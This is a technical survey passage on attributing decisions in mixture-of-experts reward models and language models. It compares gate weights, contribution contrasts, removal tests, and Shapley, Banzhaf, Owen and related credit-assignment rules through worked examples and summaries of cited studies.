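The stronger evidence in that study comes from an intervention. The team trained models with ten experts on pairs of answers whose correct ranking depends on a stated attribute. For example, one answer is better for a reader who wants clarity and the other for a reader who wants creativity. The prompts named the attribute during training but not during the test. For each of 17 attributes, the team found the expert whose highest-weighted prompts had most often named that attribute. They first removed that expert, then set its weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and shrank the other weights to fit.

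A desired flip is a pair that the model got wrong without the expert and right with it, and an undesired flip is the reverse. The model with all three penalties had the most desired flips, 4.2 percentage points more on average than the best alternative. At a weight of 1, it corrected over 60% of the errors, and its rate of undesired flips stayed low. Choosing the expert by its gate weights worked better than choosing one at random. Random experts also changed many decisions in this model because its experts differ so much.

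The pattern of a gate's weights can help a researcher find which expert scores by a given standard, but it doesn't show that an expert with a weight of 0.3 contributes 30% of a decision. At a weight of 1 the other nine experts have no influence, so that end of the test compares one expert's output with the output of the other nine (in the previous section's terms, a coalition of one with the full set minus one). Neither output depends on the weight the gate would have chosen for that expert.

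In a gentler intervention, Wang and colleagues froze the experts of models trained on general preferences and retrained only the gate, using 50 examples of a new preference. Average accuracy over seven attributes rose by 25.8 points for the model with penalties, to 72.1%, and by 9.6 points for the conventional one. ArmoRM gained 0.6 points, and its accuracy didn't change on five of the seven attributes. ArmoRM differs from the other two in size and training data, so the comparison can't show why it gained less. But it suggests that changing the gate weights may have little effect even when the experts have sensible names.

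### Multiplying the weight by the score contrast

An expert's contribution contrast is the product of its gate weight and its score contrast. *Beyond Routing Weights* tests using this product instead of the gate weight alone. Wang and colleagues put 20 linear experts on a frozen reward model and described each expert from the pairs of answers that ranked highest for it. They ranked the pairs separately by gate weight, by the size of the score contrast, and by the size of the product. They also moved the training penalties from the gate weights to the contribution contrasts, so that the model learned sparse and varied contributions.

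Ranking by the product gave better descriptions than ranking by gate weight. Gate weight produced entries such as questions about the lore of a fictional franchise, while the product produced entries such as lore questions "answered with specific in-universe explanations", which cover both the expert's subject and the kind of answer it rewards. On held-out Reddit pairs, these descriptions matched the experts' behaviour better than the earlier sparse model's descriptions did (a correlation of 0.42 against 0.34), and five human annotators also rated them higher.

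It is a separate question whether the product shows what an expert contributes to decisions. The researchers took each expert's top-ranked Reddit pairs, from the top 1% to the top 10%. For these pairs, they computed the removal flip rate from the previous section and the agreement, which is the share of pairs on which the expert alone and the full model prefer the same answer. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, both for the same model, and the last two are derived from them.

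| Pairs ranked by | Agreement | Removal flips | Agreement without a flip | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 69.6% | 22.1% |
| Score contrast | 85.6% | 7.5% | 78.1% | 14.4% |
| Product | 93.4% | 7.9% | 85.5% | 6.6% |

The product does clearly best on agreement. On removal flips, the only one of the two measures that involves an intervention, gate weight is slightly ahead, but the three figures are close enough to treat as equal.

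Whenever removing an expert flips the model's preference, that expert agreed with the original preference. Let c be the expert's contribution contrast and q the sum of the other experts' contrasts, so that the model's margin is c + q. Removing the expert leaves q, or q divided by a positive number if the gate rescales, so the preference flips only if q and c + q have opposite signs. This requires c to have the opposite sign from q and a larger magnitude, which gives c the same sign as c + q. In the remaining agreements, the other experts together already favored the same answer, so removing the expert doesn't change the preference. Under the product ranking, these remaining agreements make up 85.5% of the pairs.

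The method itself also produces part of the high agreement. The model's margin is the sum of the contribution contrasts, so if we select pairs on which one contrast is unusually large, the margin tends to have the same sign as that contrast.

A fairer comparison of the rankings uses only conflicts, the pairs on which the other experts oppose the expert. These are the flips and the disagreements. They make up 30.4% of pairs under the gate weight ranking and 14.5% under the product ranking. The expert outweighs the others in 27% of conflicts under the gate weight ranking, 34% under the score contrast ranking, and 55% under the product ranking. The product ranking therefore selects pairs on which the expert has more power, but it also selects fewer conflicts, and the two effects cancel in the flip rate.

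Agreement can be high even when no individual expert matters. The clearest example is a model that the team trained without any penalties. Its experts learned nearly identical ways of scoring, so any one of the 20 could replace the whole model, and the model could do without any one of them. Agreement was 99.8%, the highest of any version, and the flip rate was 0.02%. Strengthening the diversity penalty had roughly the opposite effect. Agreement fell from 94.3% with no diversity penalty to 89.2% with the strongest one, and the flip rate rose from 2.4% to 10.0%.

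The flip rate is also flawed, because it changes erratically with the number of experts. The next table compares models trained and ranked by the product with models trained and ranked by gate weight, both on Reddit data.

| Experts | Product: agreement | Product: flips | Gate weight: agreement | Gate weight: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.7% | 6.6% | 85.1% | 26.7% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 0.06% | 69.7% | 11.1% |
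| 20 | 93.4% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 93.5% | 0.5% | 59.1% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 86.1% | 3.1% | 58.4% | 2.2% |

With five or ten experts, removing an expert from its highest-weighted pairs changes far more decisions than removing one from its highest-product pairs. With 20 or more, the gate weight figures are poor, and agreement of 57.6% is little better than chance. Other experts must often outweigh an expert even on the pairs where its gate weights are largest, either because those weights are still small or because the others' scores are much larger. The product's flip rate rises from 0.06% to 7.9% and then falls to 0.5% as the number of experts grows, which is hard to explain except by differences in how training happened to divide the work. Wang and colleagues suggest that models with few experts may come to rely on one dominant expert. A result for one number of experts clearly shouldn't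 be generalized to others.

The product's good results also depend on training. On models trained with penalties on gate weights, ranking by the product gave 64.5% agreement and 0.2% flips, while ranking by gate weight gave 57.6% agreement and 1.3% flips. On models trained with penalties on score contrasts, the product gave 61.7% agreement and 0.1% flips, while the score contrast gave 62.2% agreement and 2.6% flips. The product also did better than gate weight on a second frozen reward model, from another family, with 94.2% agreement compared with 69.7% and 7.9% flips compared with 9.7%, although here each ranking had its own trained model.

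The contribution contrast is therefore useful for describing experts, and it measures exactly how much each one adds to the margin when the gate is fixed. It doesn't identify which decisions an expert changes. Identifying those also requires q, the combined position of the other experts, which no measure of a single expert includes.

Some gates also read the answers, which changes how an expert's contribution is calculated. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics reward model whose gate reads the whole recorded movement being scored, so an expert can have one weight for option A and another for option B. The expert's contribution is then its weight times its score for A, minus its weight times its score for B. This difference can favour A even when the expert scores both options equally.

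### Usage statistics and removal in language models

No large-scale study of reward models has yet tested whether an expert's usage statistics predict the effect of removing it. The closest test is in mixture-of-experts language models, which predict the next token rather than score answers. To shrink these models, developers often delete the least-used experts. Engmann and colleagues checked whether usage statistics predict the effect of removing an expert.

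The researchers tested four statistics for each expert in three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite): how often the gate selects it, its average gate weight when selected, the average size of its output, and how much that output varies. With five layers per model, this made 60 tests, each covering 200 positions in a text. At every position, they zeroed the active expert that ranked highest on the statistic and measured how much worse the prediction became, then did the same with the lowest-ranked active expert. If the statistic reflects what an expert contributes, zeroing the top-ranked expert should worsen the prediction more.

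None of the 60 tests met the study's standard, which corrected for the number of tests and required two different statistical tests to agree. The largest average difference was under 0.23 standard deviations. Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent, but their tables suggest a weak relation rather than none: 44 of the 60 differences are positive, including 14 of the 15 for output size. Average gate weight did worst, with 8 positive results out of 15, about what chance would produce. (The tests aren't independent of each other, so these counts are only a rough guide.)

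An average over a whole text may be too coarse a measure, so the researchers repeated the test with the gate weight at the position where they removed the expert. This time 13 of 15 differences were positive, but only one passed the corrected threshold, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations at OLMoE's last layer. Even that result is shaky, because the second statistical test gave a p-value of 0.019, which misses the corrected threshold of 0.01. The researchers had dismissed a result of nearly the same size in Qwen for failing its second test.

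In Qwen, experts with higher gate weights changed the model's internal representation more at every layer tested, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.74. This is expected because the layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight. The size of that change correlated much more weakly with the quality of the prediction, between 0.08 and 0.39.

A gated reward model differs from a language model at this second link. If the reward is a weighted sum of scores, no later step can absorb a change. The language model results apply more closely to designs in which another network processes the experts' outputs. An average gate weight is still a poor predictor in both language models and gated reward models, but the reason is simpler in the reward model, where the average contains no information about the two answers.

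Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts at once. OLMoE uses eight experts per layer at each position, and they took away the ones with the highest gate weights, one after another, at 500 positions. In the six layers they tested, the average rise in loss was as follows (loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token):

| Experts removed | Highest rise in the five earlier layers | Rise in the last layer |
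|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

The model can lose seven of its eight active experts in the earlier layers with little harm, so almost any rule for choosing which expert to delete will look successful there. This probably explains why deleting experts by usage has worked in practice even though the statistics fail the test. The damage accumulates in the last layer. The researchers place the break at the second removal, but the damage rises fairly steadily, by between 0.06 and 0.08 for each of the first five experts removed.

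Even there, the average describes few individual predictions. When seven experts were removed from the last layer, the median rise in loss was below 0.02, so the removal had little effect at half of the positions. At the worst 5% of positions, loss rose by at least 2.6, making the correct token about 14 times less likely.

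## How do single-expert scores divide joint credit?

When experts interact, each expert's effect depends on which others are present, so a single score for an expert is either one of these effects or an average of them. The usual choices are leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value. All three use the marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the model's output when expert i joins coalition S. They differ only in how much weight they give to each coalition.

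### Three ways to weight the coalitions

Leave-one-out considers a single coalition, the one containing all the other experts:

LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N \ {i}),

where N is the full set of experts and N \ {i} is the same set without expert i. In the example with citations, grounding and clarity, it gives 7, 7 and 4. These add up to 18, twice the actual reward of 9, because removing an expert destroys every joint effect that the expert takes part in. Leave-one-out therefore counts the 4 points from citations and grounding twice, and the trio's 3 points three times. Each figure is exactly right about the removal of that one expert, but the figures can't serve as shares of the total.

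The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different average in the early 1950s. Suppose that the experts join one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value is the expert's average marginal contribution at the moment it joins:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every coalition S without i.

The first bracket is the fraction of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Three experts have six possible orders. Citations add 0 in the three orders where they come before grounding, 4 in the one where they come after grounding but before clarity, and 7 in the two where they come last. Their average contribution is 18/6, or 3.

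The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, ignores orders and gives every coalition of the other experts the same weight:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], over the same coalitions.

For citations, the four marginal contributions are 0, 4, 0 and 7, and their average is 2.75. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, describe the weights in such an average as an assumption about which coalitions are likely or relevant. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. The Banzhaf value favours sizes near the middle when there are many experts, because most coalitions are about that size.

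| Expert | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (citations) | 0 | 7 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 2 (grounding) | 1 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| 3 (clarity) | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Sum | 3 | 18 | 9 | 8.25 |

The Möbius coefficients explain these numbers. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, prove that the Shapley value divides the joint effect of a group T equally, giving each member m(T)/|T|, while the Banzhaf value gives each member m(T)/2^(|T|−1). The Banzhaf fraction is the probability that a random coalition contains all the other members of T, if each expert is included with probability ½. The trio's joint effect is 3 points, so each expert gets 3 from it under leave-one-out, 1 under Shapley and 0.75 under Banzhaf. The Banzhaf value distributes all of a pair's effect but only three quarters of a trio's, so its scores sum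 to 8.25 rather than 9. For a group of five, it would distribute only 5/16 of the effect.

### Why four axioms leave only the Shapley value

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, called axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(N), the output of the full set.
- Symmetry: two experts get equal credit if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
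- Null player: an expert that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each expert's credit is the sum of its credits in those two, and multiplying a value function by a constant multiplies every credit by that constant.

Linearity is especially useful for reward models because it guarantees that an expert's credit for the difference in reward between answers A and B equals its credit for A's reward minus its credit for B's.

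The proof uses unanimity games. In the unanimity game for a group T, the output is 1 when all the members of T are active and 0 otherwise. Experts outside T never change the output, so the null player axiom gives them zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal credit. Efficiency makes the credits add up to 1, so each member gets 1/|T|. Every value function is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by its group's Möbius coefficient m(T) (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025, *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*). Linearity then requires each expert's total credit to be the sum of m(T)/|T| over all the groups it belongs to, which is the Shapley value.

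The Banzhaf value satisfies every axiom except efficiency. Researchers sometimes accept this because its rankings can be more robust to noise. Without efficiency, the remaining axioms allow a family of rules called the semivalues, which *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) describes. The simplest are the weighted Banzhaf values, where each of the other experts is active with some probability τ. An expert gets τ^(|T|−1) of the coefficient of each group T that contains it. Setting τ to ½ gives the Banzhaf value, and averaging over all τ between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value. The result approaches leave-one-out as τ approaches 1, and the expert's value alone as τ approaches 0.

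Efficiency can change the ranking of the players, although according to the same paper it is often regarded as a redundant normalisation when only the ranking matters. Besides setting the scale, efficiency settles how to weight coalitions of different sizes, and the ranking can depend on those weights. In our example, the weighted Banzhaf values are 4τ + 3τ² for citations, 1 + 3τ + 3τ² for grounding and 2 − τ + 3τ² for clarity. Clarity ranks first when τ is below 0.25, and grounding ranks first above that. Citations rank last until τ reaches 0.4, after which they overtake clarity.

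### Credit in the gated model

For the gated model with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the game is additive under zeroing, so leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores all equal the contribution contrasts. The three scores differ under rescaling, or when the output is the decision instead of the margin.

| Expert | Gate weight | Zeroing, all rules | Rescaling, leave-one-out | Rescaling, Shapley | Decision, leave-one-out | Decision, Shapley |
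|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.99 | −1.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.69 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.30 | 0.36 | 1.30 | 0 | 1 |

With rescaling, the Shapley value ranks expert 3 first even though it has the smallest gate weight. Expert 3 joins first in a third of the orders and adds its full score contrast of 4, which contributes 1.33 of its 1.69 points. The calculation is correct, but it relies heavily on a contrast that may be uninformative when the gate weight is so low. Leave-one-out always keeps the other experts active, so it gives expert 3 only 0.30. Before reporting Shapley values under rescaling, a researcher should check how much of each value comes from the expert acting alone.

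Leave-one-out gives all three experts zero credit for the decision, because removing any one of them doesn't change the preferred answer. The Shapley value splits the credit equally between experts 1 and 3. Expert 2 is a null player in this game, so it gets zero even though it shifts the margin towards B.

### Equal shares when one expert depends on another

Citations and grounding create 4 points together, beyond what either is worth alone. These points disappear if either expert is missing, so the two are equally necessary and symmetry requires them to get 2 each. Of the two, only grounding has any value alone, but the Shapley value credits that 1 point to grounding separately, so that value doesn't justify a larger share of the 4.

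A better objection is that a value function records what each coalition produces, but not whether one expert's work has to come before another's. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 1992 rule by Faigle and Kern that averages only over orders that respect such constraints. If grounding has to come before citations, only three of the six orders remain. The next table compares the resulting credits with those for the opposite constraint.

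| Expert | Grounding first | Shapley | Citations first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (citations) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 (grounding) | 0.67 | 3.5 | 6.33 |
| 3 (clarity) | 2.33 | 2.5 | 2.67 |

Making grounding the precondition lowers its credit from 3.5 to 0.67 because of an axiom that Lee and colleagues call maximal support: a joint effect goes only to members that are not preconditions for other members of the group. Grounding therefore gets none of the 4 points. The resulting credit describes what citations add once the facts have been checked, not how much the model needs the fact-checking. The Shapley value is halfway between the two constrained results, so we can read its equal split as treating both orders as equally plausible.

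Constraints are easiest to justify when they describe the computation, for instance when one expert takes another's output as input. Such constraints also exclude meaningless coalitions, such as citations scored without any grounding. When the experts run in parallel, as in most gated reward models, a constraint reflects the researcher's opinion about which standard is more basic.

Symmetry is harder to defend when one expert copies another. If an expert is worth 2 points alone and an exact copy adds nothing to it, the Shapley value gives each of them 1 point. If the original must be added first, it gets 2 and the copy gets 0. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this vulnerability, the "copier attack", as a central weakness of symmetry. Whether it matters for a reward model depends on what the credit is for. A developer who wants to reward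 the source of a training idea needs to know which expert is the original, but someone explaining a score may have no reason to prefer either.

The weighted Shapley value is a compromise that divides joint effects unequally without fixing the order. *Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games* (2022) traces it to Shapley's work in 1953 and an extension by Kalai and Samet in 1987. If grounding has a weight of 3 and the other two experts have a weight of 1 each, grounding gets 3 of the 4 points it creates with citations and 1.8 of the trio's 3 points, but it also takes 0.75 of the 1-point deduction for its overlap with clarity. The totals are 1.6 for citations, 5.05 for grounding and 2.35 for clarity, which still add up to 9.

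These weights have to come from outside the model. *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences* (2026) shows how to infer them from an evaluator's judgments about pairs of players, if those judgments are consistent with each other. For example, if the evaluator favours grounding over citations by 3 to 1 and treats citations and clarity as equals, grounding must also be favoured over clarity by 3 to 1. In their work on generalised priorities, Lee, Tang and colleagues valued the members of an ensemble of language models and found that different balances between two kinds of priority led to substantially different valuations. They therefore recommend reporting how the credits change as the priorities vary. An equal split is also an assumption, though a reasonable default when nothing is known about how the experts depend on each other.

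### When experts overlap

Efficiency has also drawn criticism. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that it gives too little credit to components whose roles overlap. They first rewrite the Shapley value as an expert's value alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions with each other expert. The interaction between i and j when the coalition T is already active is

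Iᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

A negative interaction lowers the credit of both experts. In economics, efficiency makes sense because we assume the players chose to work together, and they have good reason to do so when no interaction is negative. But a neural network uses all of its components, even when they duplicate each other's work.

One example is the function max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈), where each x is 1 if that player is present and 0 otherwise. Player 8 can produce 7 points and player 4 only 4, but player 8's Shapley value is 2.5 and player 4's is 3.25. Player 8 gets less because players 5, 6 and 7 can each produce almost as much.

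Chang and colleagues propose a rule called Aggregated Positive Interactions, or API. It keeps the formula for the Shapley value but replaces every negative interaction with zero:

APIᵢ = v({i}) + Σ w(T) · max(Iᵢⱼ(T), 0), summed over every other expert j and every coalition T without i and j.

The weight w(T) is |T|! (n − 1 − |T|)! / n!, the same as in the rewritten Shapley value. API credits players 8 and 4 with 7 and 4, respectively. When no interaction is negative, API equals the Shapley value.

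In our citation example, the only negative interaction is the overlap between grounding and clarity when no other expert is active. Ignoring it raises their credits by a third of a point each, to 3.83 and 2.83, while the credit for citations stays at 3, bringing the sum to 9.67. For the gated model's decision, API gives experts 1 and 3 a full point each, which is sensible for identifying which experts could have produced the decision on their own.

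API has the drawback that its credits don't sum to the output. In the eight-player example, they add up to 32, but the function's value is only 11. Whether the Shapley value undervalues player 8 depends on what the credit should measure. Removing player 8 lowers the output by only 1, because another player supplies 6 of its 7 points, whereas removing player 4 lowers it by 3. The Shapley value also ranks player 4 above player 8, but API does not.

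API also lacks linearity, which is a particular problem when comparing answers. In the gated model with rescaling, its credits are 2.46, −0.54 and 4.00 for the margin of A over B, and −0.60, 1.92 and −1.69 for the margin of B over A. Under a linear rule, only the signs would differ. Under API, the size of each expert's credit depends on which answer we call A, because an interaction that is negative in one direction is positive in the other. Expert 3's credit of 4.00 for A over B is almost exactly its score contrast alone, so API strengthens the distortion that rescaling had already introduced.

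Chang and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that discarding negative interactions could misrepresent a variable's influence in tasks such as regression, where a fall in the output is itself meaningful. A reward contrast is this kind of output. They tested API on image and text classifiers, where its explanations were on average 30% less complex than those of other methods. A standard Shapley method sometimes scored higher on tests that inserted or deleted parts of images, and they suggest this may be due to an approximation in their algorithm.

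Explaining the reward contrast instead of the preference probability is a simpler way to avoid some of the overlap they object to. It avoids the problem in their second example, where sums of inputs pass through the logistic function σ and the player with the largest input gets too little credit because σ has flattened out.

### Credit for a group of experts

A developer may want to know how much a group of experts contributed overall, such as ArmoRM's two helpfulness objectives. We could add the two experts' credits or calculate the group Shapley value, which treats the two experts as one player, but the results can differ.

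Suppose we merge citations and grounding into one player in our example. The pair produces 5 points alone and adds 7 when it joins clarity, so its group Shapley value is the average, 6. The separate credits add up to 3 + 3.5 = 6.5. The difference comes from how the trio's joint effect of 3 points is divided. Citations and grounding get two thirds of it as separate players but only half as a merged player, so merging them shifts half a point to clarity.

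Zheng and colleagues call this a conflict of attributions and argue that it has no general solution. The Banzhaf value avoids it when two experts are merged, because the pair's credit equals the sum of their separate credits. For citations and grounding, that is 2.75 + 3.25 = 6. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) calls this property 2-efficiency and suggests that it may be more appropriate than efficiency when interactions can't be attributed to individuals. The property doesn't extend to larger groups. Merging all three experts gives a credit of 9, but their separate Banzhaf values add up to 8.25.

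The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, takes the groups as given and ensures that the members' credits add up to their group's credit. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes a two-step calculation that gives each group its group Shapley value, then divides this among the members with a second Shapley calculation. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that averaging only over orders in which the members of each group join one after another gives the same result.

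| Expert | No groups | Citations with grounding | Citations with clarity | Grounding with clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (citations) | 3 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| 2 (grounding) | 3.5 | 3.25 | 4 | 3.25 |
| 3 (clarity) | 2.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Every column adds up to 9, and in each grouping the expert left outside the pair gains half a point. This gain makes sense when the paired experts are versions of the same thing, since splitting helpfulness into two experts shouldn't increase its share of the credit for an effect it produces with safety. It is harder to justify when they do different jobs. Naudot and colleagues warn that changing the groups changes the game, so scores calculated under different groupings aren't comparable. Grouping does reduce the computation, since sorting ArmoRM's 19 objectives into six groups would leave only 64 coalitions to evaluate.

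The credit a group gets from adding or merging may not match the damage its removal would do. In an example from Kępczyński and Skibski, players A and B create one unit of a good only when they work together, and so do C and D. Both methods give a credit of 1 to the pair A and B and also to the pair A and C, although removing A and B destroys one unit and removing A and C destroys both. Their alternative, the Union Shapley value, removes a group's members one at a time and adds up the Shapley value each has just before it is removed. It gives 0.5 to A and B, because B is worth nothing without A, and 1 to A and C. These methods, like leave-one-out and the Shapley value, measure different things about the same outputs.

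### Shapley-style scores for language-model experts

The largest uses of these rules on trained experts are in language models. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley values for all 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts in each of 32 layers. They divided credit for the model's performance on nine tasks: three kinds of arithmetic, identifying five languages, and naming capital cities. The 256! possible orders are too many to enumerate, so the researchers sampled 1,000, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor. A reward model with five experts has only 120 orders, so researchers can calculate its Shapley values exactly.

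One expert near the start of the network dominated every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer had little effect. In the early layers, the experts that mattered for one task tended to matter for all of them, while later experts were more specialised.

Dixit and colleagues then removed experts according to their arithmetic credit and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The full model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-ranked expert lowered it about as much. Without the top 40, accuracy fell to zero. The ranking clearly separates important experts from unimportant ones, even on a task that wasn't used to calculate it. But the test compared only the two ends of the ranking, so it doesn't show that Shapley values work better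 than a score that takes less compute, such as leave-one-out.

The Shapley average may also be poorly suited to so large a model. Experts join in random order, so about half of the measurements are made with more than half of the experts missing. A model that fails completely without its 40 best experts probably answers few questions correctly in that state, so those measurements would be weak evidence of what an expert does in the working model. Dixit and colleagues also point out that it's impossible to tell from individual contributions alone whether two units are redundant.

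*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) uses a Shapley-style score to choose which experts to delete from a language model. To save computation, it scores experts without removing any. It runs the intact model on 25 examples of a task and records which set of k experts the gate selects for each token. A set's value is the number of times the gate selected it. Estimating what expert i adds to a set A, its marginal contribution, also requires a value for A without i, but the gate always selects exactly k experts, so this smaller set never occurs. SHAPE substitutes the number of different recorded sets that contain the remaining members of A, multiplied by a scaling factor. The factor is the largest number, up to 1, that keeps all of the expert's marginal contributions from being negative. The expert's score is its average marginal contribution over the recorded sets that include it, divided by k.

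Zhang states that the result isn't the exact Shapley value, and the gap is wide. The value function reflects only what the gate selected, not the quality of the model's output. The scaling factor can also cancel most of the correction for the other experts. Suppose a gate selects pairs, and expert E appears 90 times with F and once with G. If F appears in four different recorded pairs and G in three, the scaling factor can't exceed 1/3, because a larger one would make E's contribution to the pair with G negative. E's marginal contributions are then 90 − 4/3 and 1 − 1, which give a score of 22.2. Averaging the two counts and dividing by k, with no correction, would give 22.75, so the score in this case almost entirely measures how often the gate selects E's typical partnerships.

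SHAPE nevertheless did well as a method for shrinking models. The next table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks after deleting 40% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. EASY-EP is an earlier method that scores experts one at a time. The last column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Method | All seven benchmarks | Without GPQA-Diamond |
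|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| SHAPE | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| EASY-EP | 79.1 | 83.4 |
| Selection frequency | 57.3 | 63.5 |

Nearly all of SHAPE's lead over EASY-EP comes from that one benchmark, where deleting experts raised accuracy from 58.6% to 67.7%. Such a large gain from deletion is surprising, so this lead is weak evidence that accounting for coalitions helps. SHAPE's lead over selection frequency is much larger and appears on every benchmark.

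This success is consistent with Engmann and colleagues' null result on usage statistics. They say their result doesn't show that pruning by such statistics fails in practice. SHAPE's benchmark scores show that the experts it keeps are enough for the task, but Zhang didn't test whether an expert's score predicts the damage from removing that expert. A reward model's developer would need an attribution to predict that damage.

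## How do interaction indices describe joint credit?

In the example with citations, grounding and clarity, citations have a Shapley value of 3. They would have the same value in an additive model where they were worth 3 points alone, so a list of single scores can't distinguish the two models. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) also points out that a component can get a Shapley value of zero while taking part in several joint effects, if those effects have opposite signs.

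An interaction index scores pairs and larger groups of experts as well as single experts. Most work on these indices concerns input features, such as the words of a review, but the definitions require only a value function, so they also apply to experts. Several indices are in use, and they give different scores even on small examples.

### Interaction in one context

Let the context T be the coalition of other experts that are already active. As in the API rule above, the interaction of two experts in that context is one expert's marginal contribution with the other active minus its marginal contribution without it. This is one case of the discrete derivative, which has a value for any group S:

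Δ(S; T) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(T ∪ L), summed over every subset L of S.

The discrete derivative for a single expert is its marginal contribution. For three experts, it is how much the interaction between two of them changes when the third joins.

If no other expert is active, Δ(S; T) is the Möbius coefficient m(S). In a larger context it is the sum of m(S ∪ L) over every subset L of the context, an identity that Gevaert and Saeys use. Each expert in the context therefore brings in the joint effects of larger groups. Our example has two contexts for each pair:

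| Pair | No other expert active | Third expert active |
|---|---|---|
| Citations and grounding | 4 | 7 |
| Citations and clarity | 0 | 3 |
| Grounding and clarity | −1 | 2 |

Every pair gains 3 points in the second column because the trio's Möbius coefficient is 3. The number of contexts grows quickly with more experts. A pair of ArmoRM's 19 objectives has 2¹⁷ (131,072) contexts, so any readable description has to summarise them.

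### Averaging the interaction over contexts

The oldest of these indices in common use is the Shapley interaction index:

The interaction index of a set S of experts is I(S) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] · Δ(S; T), where the sum runs over every coalition T of experts outside S.

For pairs, the Shapley interaction index gives the same total weight to each context size. In our example, that means averaging the two columns of the table, which gives 5.5 for citations and grounding, 1.5 for citations and clarity, and 0.5 for grounding and clarity. For single experts, the index equals the Shapley value.

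*An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) credits the interaction index for pairs to Murofushi and Soneda, who proposed it in 1993 for criteria in decision problems. Michel Grabisch extended it to larger groups in 1997. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999), Roubens and Grabisch gave four axioms for the index. Three adapt the Shapley value's axioms: linearity, symmetry, and a dummy axiom under which an expert that adds the same amount to every coalition has no interactions. The fourth, a recursive axiom, derives the scores of pairs from those of single experts, the scores of trios from those of pairs, and so on.

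Under the recursive axiom, the interaction between citations and grounding is the difference between the Shapley value of citations when grounding is always active and their value when it is never active. If grounding is always active, the Shapley value of citations is 5.5, the average of the 4 points they add without clarity and the 7 they add with it. If grounding is never active, their Shapley value is 0, so the interaction is 5.5. The index therefore measures how much one expert's average contribution depends on another expert being present.

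The Banzhaf interaction index, which Roubens introduced in 1996, gives every context the same weight:

I(S) = (1 / 2^(n−|S|)) · Σ Δ(S; T), summed over the same coalitions.

The Banzhaf interaction index satisfies the same axioms but extends the Banzhaf value, and like that value it stays consistent when two experts merge. If we merge citations and grounding into one expert, its interaction with clarity is 9 − 5 − 2 = 2, the sum of the two separate interactions with clarity, 1.5 + 0.5. This equality also holds for the Shapley index with three experts, but it can fail with four or more.

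Averaging can hide the fact that an interaction changes sign between contexts. Grounding and clarity overlap on their own (−1) and reinforce each other alongside citations (+2), but both indices give a mild synergy of 0.5. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) propose in *Technical Note* to separate the Shapley interaction by context size. The component of order m is the average interaction over all contexts with m other experts, and the index is the average of these components. With five experts, each pair has only four components, so a developer could easily report them all.

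### Why these scores don't add up to the reward

The three Shapley values in our example sum to 9, the full reward. The pair scores add another 7.5 and the trio's score adds 3, for a total of 19.5. The Shapley values already contain shares of every joint effect, so adding the pair scores to them counts joint effects more than once.

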